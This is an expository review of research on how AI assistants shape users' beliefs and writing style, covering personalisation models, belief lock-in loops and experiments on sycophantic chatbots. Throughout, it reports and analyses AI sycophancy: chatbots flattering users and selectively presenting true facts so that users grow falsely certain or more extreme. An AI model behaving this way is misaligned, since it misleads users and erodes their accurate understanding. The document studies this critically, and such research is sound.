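The paper compares three arrangements. In the first, everyone shares a model that never changes. In the second, everyone shares a model that its developer keeps retraining on what the users write. In the third, each person has a personalised model that learns partly from that person's writing and partly from everyone's, and ρ (rho) is the share it learns from its own user.

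A retrained model ends up at an average of its users' preferred styles. A personalised one ends up between that average and its own user's style, and the writer settles at

settled style = η × preferred style + (1 − η) × everyone's average, where η = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ).

The table shows the results when every writer has a λ of one half.

| Arrangement | Where a writer settles | Difference between two writers that remains |
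|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | Halfway between their own style and the model's | 50% |
| Shared and retrained | Halfway between their own style and the users' average | 50% |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | Three quarters their own style, one quarter the users' average | 75% |
| Fully personalised, ρ = 1 | Their own style | 100% |

Retraining by itself changes what the writers converge on, but not how close together they get. In the paper's simulations, the retrained model did leave less variety than the fixed one, partly because some writers conformed more than others, which brought writers closer together under retraining. The main measure of variety also depends on which styles the writers have, not only on how far apart they are.

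The simulations followed 100 writers through 200 rounds. Variety started at about 0.175, on a measure where 0 means everyone writes identically. It ended at 0.057 when the personalised models learned only from the whole population, and at 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. In between, variety dipped below its final level after about five rounds and then partly recovered, because every personalised model started as the same base model. In an experiment that stopped early, this dip could look like a lasting loss.

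Thejaswi and colleagues state that their analysis covers linguistic form, not content or perspective. Their equations would apply to beliefs only if each person had a fixed view they kept returning to. That describes a committed partisan fairly well, but someone who has never thought about rent control has no view to return to.

Personalisation always preserves variety in this framework because λ stays the same however personal the model becomes. If people conform more to a model that seems to know them, personalisation can reduce variety instead. With an impersonal model and λ at 0.5, half of the difference between two writers survives. If setting ρ to 0.5 raised λ to 0.8, only a third would survive. As in the small model, the outcome depends on how much extra influence an assistant gains by adapting to its user, which has not been measured.

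The paper also models how much conformity writers would choose. Conforming makes their writing easier to read but less authentic and less distinctive. Each writer ignores that conforming also makes others less distinctive, by leaving them one less person to stand out from. If clarity is worth 3 to each writer, and authenticity and distinctiveness are worth 1 each, writers choose λ = 2/3, although they would all be better off at 1/2. Variety, which the paper measures by squared distances, is then less than half what it would be at 1/2.

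This result assumes that writers' styles differ from the model's in unrelated ways. When two writers have similar quirks, the second can become more distinctive if the first conforms to the model. People also probably don't value distinctive opinions the way they value a distinctive style. Many would rather agree with their friends, so conformity would benefit them.

### When an assistant learns from its own users

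If an assistant's default comes partly from its users, it can return their own beliefs to them as expert advice. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* models this for people who also learn from their neighbours. Everyone in the model ends up with the same belief with or without the AI, because people who keep averaging one another's views eventually agree. Averaging models like this one therefore can't show that assistants cause agreement. The AI does change which belief people agree on. If it retrains quickly, it mostly repeats what members of the larger group already tell one another, and no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI.

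In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, everyone makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines their own evidence with what they hear from others, giving more weight to beliefs held with more confidence.

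A trust matrix records who listens to whom. This is the matrix for an AI and two people:

| | Trust in the AI | Trust in Ana | Trust in Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Ana | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A trust of 1 means counting the other party's confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The lambdas for trust are unrelated to the lambda for writing style. Ana and Ben never talk to each other, but each talks to the AI, which learns from both.

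The problem is double counting. Ana tells the AI what she believes, and the AI includes her belief in the summary it sends to everyone. Ana treats the summary as independent evidence, although part of it is her own earlier opinion. She becomes more confident, the AI learns from her new confidence, and the cycle repeats.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much confidence comes back. Let N be the number of parties including the AI, so that there are N − 1 people. One unit of a person's confidence counts as λ₁ to the AI. The AI passes it on to all N − 1 people, and each counts it as λ₂ of what they hear. A full loop therefore multiplies the original unit by

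(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, old opinions fade with each loop and new measurements take over. If it is above 1, old opinions grow exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon counts for almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove that in the first case everyone reaches the truth, and that in the second the probability of reaching it is zero. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which would reach the truth anyway. The proof concerns the beliefs people form after listening to the AI.)

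With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of only 0.1 in each direction. Ten loops shrink an old opinion to 12 percent of its original weight if trust is 0.09, but multiply that weight almost sevenfold if trust is 0.11.

The theorem is about whether people reach the truth, not whether they agree. Below the threshold people also come to agree, but only because they are learning the truth. Above it, a belief counts as "false" if it isn't exactly right. In a group of a hundred, people's early errors largely cancel out, so the group might settle very close to the truth but be far too sure of its answer. The danger is greater when everyone's errors lean the same way, which they don't in this model.

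The low threshold also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, so lock-in is less certain than the formula makes it look for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the threshold would be λ₂ = 1 for any population size. Beliefs would then lock in only if people counted the AI's confidence at more than face value.

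The model's AI learns from its users at every step, whereas developers retrain real assistants at intervals. If each loop took six months, the sevenfold growth in the example would take five years. In that time, people would also talk to each other and check facts, which the model leaves out.

The AI in the theorem sends everyone the same summary and flatters no one, so agreeableness enters only indirectly. A fully personalised assistant would form a separate loop with each user, and each loop would lock in if λ₁ × λ₂ > 1. Qiu and colleagues describe this as shrinking the echo chamber from one for everybody to one for each person. Millions of people would become entrenched in their beliefs with no reason to become more alike, so in this model only a shared loop makes a population converge.

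The paper also tests the idea with simulated conversations and, separately, with real chat logs. In the simulations, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model also played an authority who could see the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and then restated their beliefs in under ten words. Another model scored each belief from 0 to 1, with the most extreme positions at the two ends.

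On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. In one transcript that shows the echo effect, a simulated person who thought Ginsburg's choice was selfish got the same sentence back from the authority, word for word, and then cited "the authority's confirmation" as a reason for believing it.

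The instructions probably account for much of this. They required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, so it couldn't propose a compromise that nobody already held. They also described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. Under these rules, moderate opinions had little chance of surviving. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so it can't test the threshold, which depends on the relative weight of old opinions and new measurements.

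It is also hard to tell how much of the convergence came from the feedback loop. A hundred copies of one model share that model's leanings, so they might drift toward the same answer just by restating their beliefs 200 times. Comparing these runs with runs in which no copy consulted the authority would show how much the loop contributed.

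## Does agreement make users more certain or more extreme?

Agreement can make users more certain of what they already think, and slightly more extreme. The clearest evidence comes from chatbots that researchers instructed to agree with users. Among ordinary chatbots, one raised people's confidence in wrong answers to a number puzzle, but another did not significantly change how extreme people's views on gun control were.

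### How agreement can look like evidence

Agreement can mislead even people who reason perfectly, if they mistake examples chosen to fit their beliefs for a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief.

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60 percent chance that a new speed limit has made their city safer. If it has, accidents will have fallen on 80 percent of streets. If it hasn't, they will still have fallen on 20 percent by luck. Each person tells an assistant their opinion and gets the figures for one street. An unbiased assistant would pick the street at random, but a sycophantic one picks it as if the user were right. A supporter of the limit therefore has an 80 percent chance of hearing that accidents fell, and a sceptic has a 20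 percent chance.

Someone who hears about a fall, and assumes that the assistant picked the street at random, will raise their belief from 60 percent to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86 percent.

Someone who hears about a street with no fall will drop to 27 percent. Both changes are mistakes. The choice of street depended on what the user had said, not on whether the limit works, so the user has learned nothing about the limit and should have stayed at 60 percent.

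Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice an opinion as often as they believe it, so 60 of the 100 say the limit works and 40 say it doesn't. On average, 56 people then hear about a fall and 44 don't. The average belief is still exactly 60 percent, although no individual's belief is, and Batista and Griffiths prove that agreement of this kind never changes the average. If the conversations continue, about 60 people will become certain that the limit works and about 40 that it doesn't, whatever the truth is. If the assistant had picked streets at random, nearly everyone would eventually have learned whether the limit works.

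In this example, agreement drives apart people who started with the same belief, but this result depends on how they state their opinions. If people always told the assistant whichever view they thought more likely, all 100 would first say that the limit works, and about 80 would end up certain of it. An assistant with no message of its own can therefore strengthen a leaning that most people already share.

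### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Many think of something like "numbers that go up by two" and look for more examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. They can't learn from such examples that the real rule is broader. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even.

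A chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave each player two more sequences. After each one, players stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
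| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

A fifth version had instructions to praise players' thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8 percent of its players found the rule.

Players found the rule no more often with the ordinary chatbot than with one instructed to confirm every guess. Players who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Deliberately contradicting players' guesses helped less, and its advantage over confirming them could be due to chance. Perhaps this is because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still suggests numbers rising in equal steps, whereas a random sequence rules out several patterns at once.

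The ordinary chatbot raised players' confidence by only 5 points, while random sequences lowered it by 57. Since most players guessed wrong, losing confidence was the right response. Agreement did harm here mainly by keeping players from having doubts they should have had. This fits the earlier finding that models express disapproval of a user's conduct far less often than human advisers do.

The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because people tend to guess a rule narrower than the real one, and examples that confirm their guess then don't help them find the real rule. The task also took only about five minutes and involved number patterns, which people don't have strong feelings about. The groups may also differ slightly, since 16 percent of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

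### Misleading people with true facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a chatbot could mislead an ideal reasoner without stating anything false. They wanted to explain why some people come out of long conversations with chatbots believing, for example, that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

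Their simulated user starts out giving a 50 percent chance to each of two answers, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot picks a fact at random, and in a sycophantic reply, it picks whichever best supports the opinion the user just voiced. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level.

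When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half of the users became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. This is unsurprising, because such replies contain no information about the world. In another version, the chatbot could only choose between two true facts. If a user voices the false opinion, a randomly chosen fact will support it 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic reply will support it 64 percent of the time, because it uses a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two is available (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64).

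Most of what this user hears therefore favours the false answer, although all of it is true. Each fact that favours the false answer multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5, so hearing 12 more facts for it than against it raises the user's confidence in it from 50 to 99 percent.

Fewer users became certain of a false answer when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. Sycophancy also helped users who happened to voice the true answer, with 84 percent of sycophantic replies supporting them. So people who began with identical beliefs again became confident in opposite answers.

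Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and tried to work out how much. These users were misled less often than users who hadn't been warned, but some were still misled. When the chatbot could invent facts, moderate flattery misled them more than heavy flattery, which was easy to detect. A chatbot that only selected true facts misled them more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

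Users who expect flattery fare better in the earlier example from Conlon and Schwardmann's model, because they know how far the AI shifts its message and can subtract the shift. In the present model, users have to estimate the shift from the same replies that are misleading them.

Ellul thought modern propagandists also selected true facts, as in the attacks on Mendès-France. In the simulation, the assistant does this only to please the user, with no propagandist directing it. But the simulated user spends 100 rounds on one question and hears about it from nobody else, and the researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily. We can use the model to explain how a careful person might become certain of something false, but not to estimate how often that happens.

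### Chatbots that agree about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on people's real political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the unmodified chatbot, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and another with a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after.

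Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the second experiment used GPT-5 and had 1,019 people discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the unmodified chatbot and instead compared versions that gave facts with versions that only validated or disagreed.

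Sycophantic chatbots made people both more extreme and more certain. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports increases of 2.68 percentage points in extremity and 4.04 in certainty. A chatbot that challenged users reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. Repeated conversations might add to them, or people might soon reach a limit.

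The unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Iyer concludes that it didn't behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. That is plausible, because other tests have found that assistants often hold back on political controversies even when they readily approve of users' personal conduct. A small effect may also have gone undetected. But the 2.68-point increase shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to agree, and should not be treated as an estimate of ordinary chatbots' effect on their users.

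This also makes the number puzzle results less surprising. In that puzzle, the unmodified chatbot chose which examples people saw and tended to pick ones that fitted their guesses. An assistant that answers a question about gun control with arguments from both sides agrees with the user much less, even if it sounds friendly.

The third experiment separated the effect of validating users from the effect of giving them one-sided facts. Sycophantic chatbots left people more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. So flattery may bring people back, but one-sided facts cause most of the change in their attitudes, as the theoretical models would predict. If a developer removed the compliments but kept the same selection of facts, people would enjoy the chatbot less but become almost as entrenched.

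After talking to sycophantic chatbots, people also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered these chatbots unbiased and the ones that challenged them highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. This is good evidence for the low awareness that Ellul expected, since people noticed bias mainly when it went against them.

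Given a choice, people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a disagreeable one. This doesn't conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people can get too much agreement, because a chatbot designed to challenge users is an unusual alternative.

### Chatbots that agree about quarrels

The effects look larger when people ask about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who also compared 11 models with human advisers, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. The quarrels came from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had set the sycophantic version of the chatbot to approve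 about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
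| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people knew the other person and had already formed an opinion. Even these quarrels gave the chatbot a fairly good chance of changing people's beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they asked about ambiguous situations to leave room for beliefs to change, and about relatively low-stakes ones to avoid distressing people.

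Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label significantly affected these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. An AI label would therefore probably do little to protect users. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain their effect. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

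These experiments can't show how much the sycophantic replies changed anyone, because they had no group without AI and no neutral replies. In the live conversations, participants' average rating for being in the right was about 4.2 after critical replies and 5.2 after sycophantic ones, but agreement may have raised the ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. Rathje and colleagues avoided this problem by including a control group that talked about pets.

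Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared approving replies with critical ones. Their comparison shows what would happen if assistants criticised people who now get approval, but not whether someone who consults an agreeable assistant ends up surer than someone who just thinks the matter over. Adding a neutral reply would not have easily solved this problem, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

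People seeking personal advice also did not seem to recognise that the agreeable chatbot was less objective. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective. Those who considered their adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement. In the political experiments, by contrast, people thought the challenging chatbot was the biased one.

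Agreement might have a longer-term effect by changing how people rely on their friends. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. After a sycophantic chatbot affirmed them, people expected that feeling understood by those closest to them would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss their problem further. Over the three weeks, the chatbot kept making people feel good, but they became no more intellectually humble and grew less satisfied with their real social lives. If people therefore take fewer problems to their friends, they will hear fewer of the objections those friends would have raised.

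### Does entrenchment help or hinder conformity?

Entrenchment resembles the crystallization that Ellul saw in newspaper readers. It keeps people in the beliefs they already hold. Integration propaganda is supposed to do this and also make people hold the same beliefs, which agreement alone does not do. If agreement makes people on both sides more extreme as well as more certain, it pushes their beliefs further apart.

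Agreement makes an assistant's replies welcome, but if it also makes users more certain, they could move less toward the assistant's default position, and their opinions could converge less. In the small model of repeated advice, 50 consultations with an assistant that mostly mirrored its users reduced the spread of opinion to 61 percent of its original level. If growing certainty made users half as responsive throughout, the spread would fall only to 78 percent.

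An agreeable assistant that entrenches its users' beliefs supports conformity mainly where people already think alike, because it strengthens the assumptions that nearly everyone shares. In a country split into two camps, the same assistant would make the split last longer.

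## Do users who start on opposite sides end up closer together?

Users who start on opposite sides usually end up slightly closer together after talking to an ordinary assistant, at least when they are making practical decisions. Instructing the assistant to agree more removes nearly all of this effect. The evidence is weaker for moral questions, and there is little for political ones.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

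The best evidence comes from the main experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each one ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the set from earlier economics research, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result. In one task, people decided how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger or worked out how much tax somebody owed. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the answer could affect somebody's pay.

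People first clicked a button to show which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then made their final decision, either immediately or, in other tasks, after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and their instructions differed by one sentence, which told the sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning.

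The main measure was the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. Without an assistant, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations (SD). After a conversation with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.81 SD, as each side had moved about 0.1 SD toward the other.

| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
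| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Change in the gap between the two sides' decisions | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Change in the gap between their certainty about which direction was right | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |

So the sycophantic assistant did not push people's decisions apart, but it did make each side surer of its own direction.

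Two conversations from the experiment illustrate the difference. Both users leaned toward putting little money into a group fund, which multiplies contributions and splits them among three people. One user talked to the ordinary assistant, which agreed that holding back was tempting, then suggested giving 40 to 50 percent as a middle option. This user gave $1.61 out of $3. The other user told the sycophantic assistant that people tend to be ungenerous. It replied that the user's experience was "a valuable guide", and the user gave nothing.

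If half of the people lean each way and the spread within each side stays the same, closing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 SD reduces the overall spread of decisions by only about 5 percent.

Three yes-or-no tasks also inflate the measured convergence. Suppose nine out of ten people who lean toward cooperating with a partner would cooperate. If a conversation made some of them answer at random, fewer would cooperate, and the gap would narrow without anyone learning anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these yes-or-no choices with people's certainty about them, the convergence fell to 0.14 SD. That is probably the safer estimate, and it is still clearly different from zero.

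The result also surprised specialists. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict it, 82.3 percent expected the assistant to drive the two sides further apart. They had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic, but economists and computer scientists made the same mistake at similar rates. Only 2.4 percent predicted both that the assistant would bring the two sides closer together and that more sycophancy would counteract this.

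### Do users see through the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the assistant gives people useful information and that people discount the flattery they have come to expect. The first part has decent support. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after talking to the ordinary assistant. Decisions also converged more in conversations where it raised more opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. Longer conversations didn't produce more convergence, and supportive arguments didn't make the opposing ones more effective. (These are correlations, and users partly determine what an assistant talks about.)

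The claim about discounting is harder to establish. In the formal model from earlier, users subtract the flattery they expect. If they then move a fraction w of the way toward what remains,

change in the gap = w × (2 × unexpected flattery − starting gap).

Suppose two people have $1,000 each, and the first plans to put $200 in the stock fund while the second plans to put in $800. The assistant's honest advice would be $500 for both. An ordinary assistant shifts its advice by $100 toward each user's plan, so it recommends $400 to the first and $600 to the second. A very sycophantic one shifts it by $350 and recommends $150 and $850. Each person then moves a fifth of the way toward the advice as they understand it.

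| Flattery in the advice | Flattery users expect | Advice as users understand it | Final investments | Gap (from $600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $500 and $500 | $260 and $740 | $480 |
| $350 | $100 | $250 and $750 | $210 and $790 | $580 |
| $350 | $350 | $500 and $500 | $260 and $740 | $480 |
| $100 | None | $400 and $600 | $240 and $760 | $520 |
| $350 | None | $150 and $850 | $190 and $810 | $620 |

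The top two rows roughly reproduce the experiment. Users accustomed to ordinary flattery close about a fifth of the gap between them when they use the ordinary assistant, and almost none of it when they use the more sycophantic one. The middle row is a prediction that if users got used to heavy flattery, they would discount it, and it would no longer keep them apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann find support in the results for people who rarely use AI, who should be worse at spotting flattery. After talking to the ordinary assistant, people who used AI less than weekly ended up 0.10 SD closer together, compared with 0.26 SD for those who used it at least weekly.

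But the results for the more sycophantic assistant don't fit the model, which predicts that people who expect no flattery will respond to extra flattery as strongly as anyone else. In the table, extra flattery widens the gap by $100 for both kinds of user, which leaves the inexperienced ones further apart than they began. In the experiment, it reduced convergence by 0.23 SD among frequent users but by only about 0.06 SD among infrequent users, and it didn't drive the infrequent users apart.

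A simpler explanation is that infrequent users, who rated the conversations as considerably less useful, paid less attention to the assistant. If they moved only a tenth of the way toward the advice but discounted flattery as well as other users, the gap in the example would be $540 with the ordinary assistant and $590 with the sycophantic one, which is close to the pattern in the data. The estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, but they give little reason to think that people learn to discount flattery with experience.

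Users can converge even if they don't recognize the assistant's tendency to agree with them. In the table, users who take the ordinary assistant's advice at face value still finish $80 closer together, because that advice is less extreme than their own plans.

### Does it happen when there is no right answer?

People who calculate a tax bill correctly will agree about it, but that is little evidence of whether an assistant can reduce disagreement over values. The results by type of task are therefore more informative than the average. They are based on people's certainty rather than their yes-or-no choices, and the ranges show the uncertainty around each estimate.

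| Type of task | Change in the gap with the ordinary assistant | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 tasks | −0.14 SD | −0.21 to −0.06 |
| 7 with a correct answer | −0.18 SD | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| 23 without one | −0.13 SD | −0.21 to −0.04 |
| 8 moral tasks | −0.07 SD | −0.21 to +0.07 |
| 22 other tasks | −0.16 SD | −0.25 to −0.07 |

People converged on tasks without a correct answer too, so arithmetic can't explain the whole effect. Many of those tasks were about taste or risk, however, such as what to pay for coffee. On the moral tasks, the convergence was half the average and not significant. The range includes an effect as large as elsewhere, and also a slight move apart. (Conlon and Schwardmann report no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which is correct but leaves both possibilities open.)

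In six of the eight moral tasks, a higher answer meant being more generous, cooperative or open with others. People who had leaned toward the lower answer moved up by about 0.10 SD, while those who had leaned toward the higher one hardly moved. With the more sycophantic assistant, those already leaning high moved up by another 0.14 SD. This looks more like a mild common pull toward generosity, which agreement strengthens among people who already lean that way, than like both sides moving toward the middle. The 0.10 SD shift is only borderline significant, so it needs to be replicated.

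Public policy hardly features in the experiment. One task asked how much the government should spend to cure a disease that would make 100 people ill for a month. Another described an imaginary bipartisan bill that would give every household $5,000 and cause 10 percent inflation. Neither divides people along familiar party lines, and only about 170 people did each task under each condition, so an average-sized effect could easily go undetected. Conlon and Schwardmann called their overall result "depolarization" in an earlier version, but in the October 2026 version they describe it as convergence, which is a better word for decisions like these.

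### Political research with a chatbot or a search engine

The experiment also doesn't show whether AI brings people together more than other sources of advice. The comparison group got no advice at all, so a leaflet or a sensible friend might have brought participants together just as much. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using either an AI model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an ordinary search engine.

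Doing research made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and chatbots were no better or worse at this than search engines. It also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. This shift was nearly identical among chatbot and search engine users, so it doesn't appear to come from left-leaning chatbots. The main difference was that chatbot users took 6 to 10 percent less time.

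In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed beliefs more than the standard chatbot did. This may be because participants were checking factual claims, and a chatbot has less room to flatter someone who wants to know whether a statement is true.

These results make it harder to blame assistants in particular for convergence that any source of information might cause. They don't rule out an effect specific to assistants, because Luettgau and colleagues measured average shifts, which can occur without any fall in disagreement, and left out models known for a strong political slant. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested deliberately slanted models and found that people tended to move toward the slant, even when it opposed their own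 party's usual position. On liberal topics, the study's neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, which doesn't necessarily bring them closer together.

### Why other experiments found entrenchment

Differences in the chatbots' instructions explain much of the apparent conflict between Conlon and Schwardmann's results and the experiments in which agreement made people more extreme. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the chatbots that made people's political views more extreme were instructed to agree, while the unmodified GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant also made people on each side more confident in the direction of their views. In both cases, the ordinary product did less harm than the one researchers had altered.

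Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle is an exception, because an ordinary chatbot made people more confident in wrong guesses. But the chatbot mostly gave them examples that fit those guesses, whereas investment advice usually mentions both risk and return. An ordinary assistant may therefore entrench people's views when it offers only confirming material, and bring them closer together when it presents arguments on both sides.

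The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared sycophantic replies about quarrels with critical ones and had no group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann did have a no-chat group. In their study, the ordinary assistant brought the two sides closer together. The more sycophantic one cancelled that convergence, but it didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without any advice. Without the no-chat group, a reader would see only that the gap was 0.18 SD wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the ordinary one, and would conclude that sycophancy drives people apart.

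A study's conclusion can also depend on whether it measures positions or certainty. After talking to the ordinary assistant, people were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even though their decisions had moved away from their initial leanings. This is closer to what Ellul expected of integration propaganda, in which people adopt a more common view and feel surer that it is their own. Someone who measured only confidence might mistake it for entrenchment.

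This evidence doesn't show that ordinary assistants would bring partisans together. People are less attached to a savings decision than to their position on abortion or in a family quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may work differently where identity is at stake. Their participants were also more interested in talking to AI about complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones.

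### Chatbots that oppose, balance or bridge

If opposing arguments produce the convergence, a chatbot that argues back should change more minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 83 students, who discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. A chatbot running GPT-3.5 opposed everything they said, supported it, or gave one argument on each side. Of the students with the opposing chatbot, 59 percent changed their stance, compared with 31 percent with the balanced chatbot and 33 percent with the supportive one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, and there was no group without a chatbot. Because a third of students changed their stance even with the supportive chatbot, some of these changes probably had little to do with the arguments.

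The students then discussed the same question with a person who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of exchanges, compared with 31 percent for those whose chatbot had opposed them. Students may have copied their chatbot's manner. An agreeable assistant could make people more polite toward opponents without changing their opinions, although one scripted discussion is weak evidence. Students also trusted the opposing chatbot less, which would limit its appeal as a product.

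A person can also defend their own view while a chatbot supplies the objections. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.43 SD further toward the other side than people who defended it in an essay. For people who argued against their own view, using the chatbot had no additional effect, presumably because they were already producing the opposing arguments. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

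In other experiments, researchers try to improve how opponents feel about each other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. For the comparison group, the chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

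A chatbot that posed as a supporter of the opposing party and agreed with people had the largest effect. It reduced the gap in warmth they felt toward the two parties by 11 percent, and the gap they perceived between the parties' positions by 19 percent. A chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party and disagreed with them also narrowed both gaps, but largely by making people feel colder toward their own party and more distant from its views. People's own positions did not change in any version. At least a month later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

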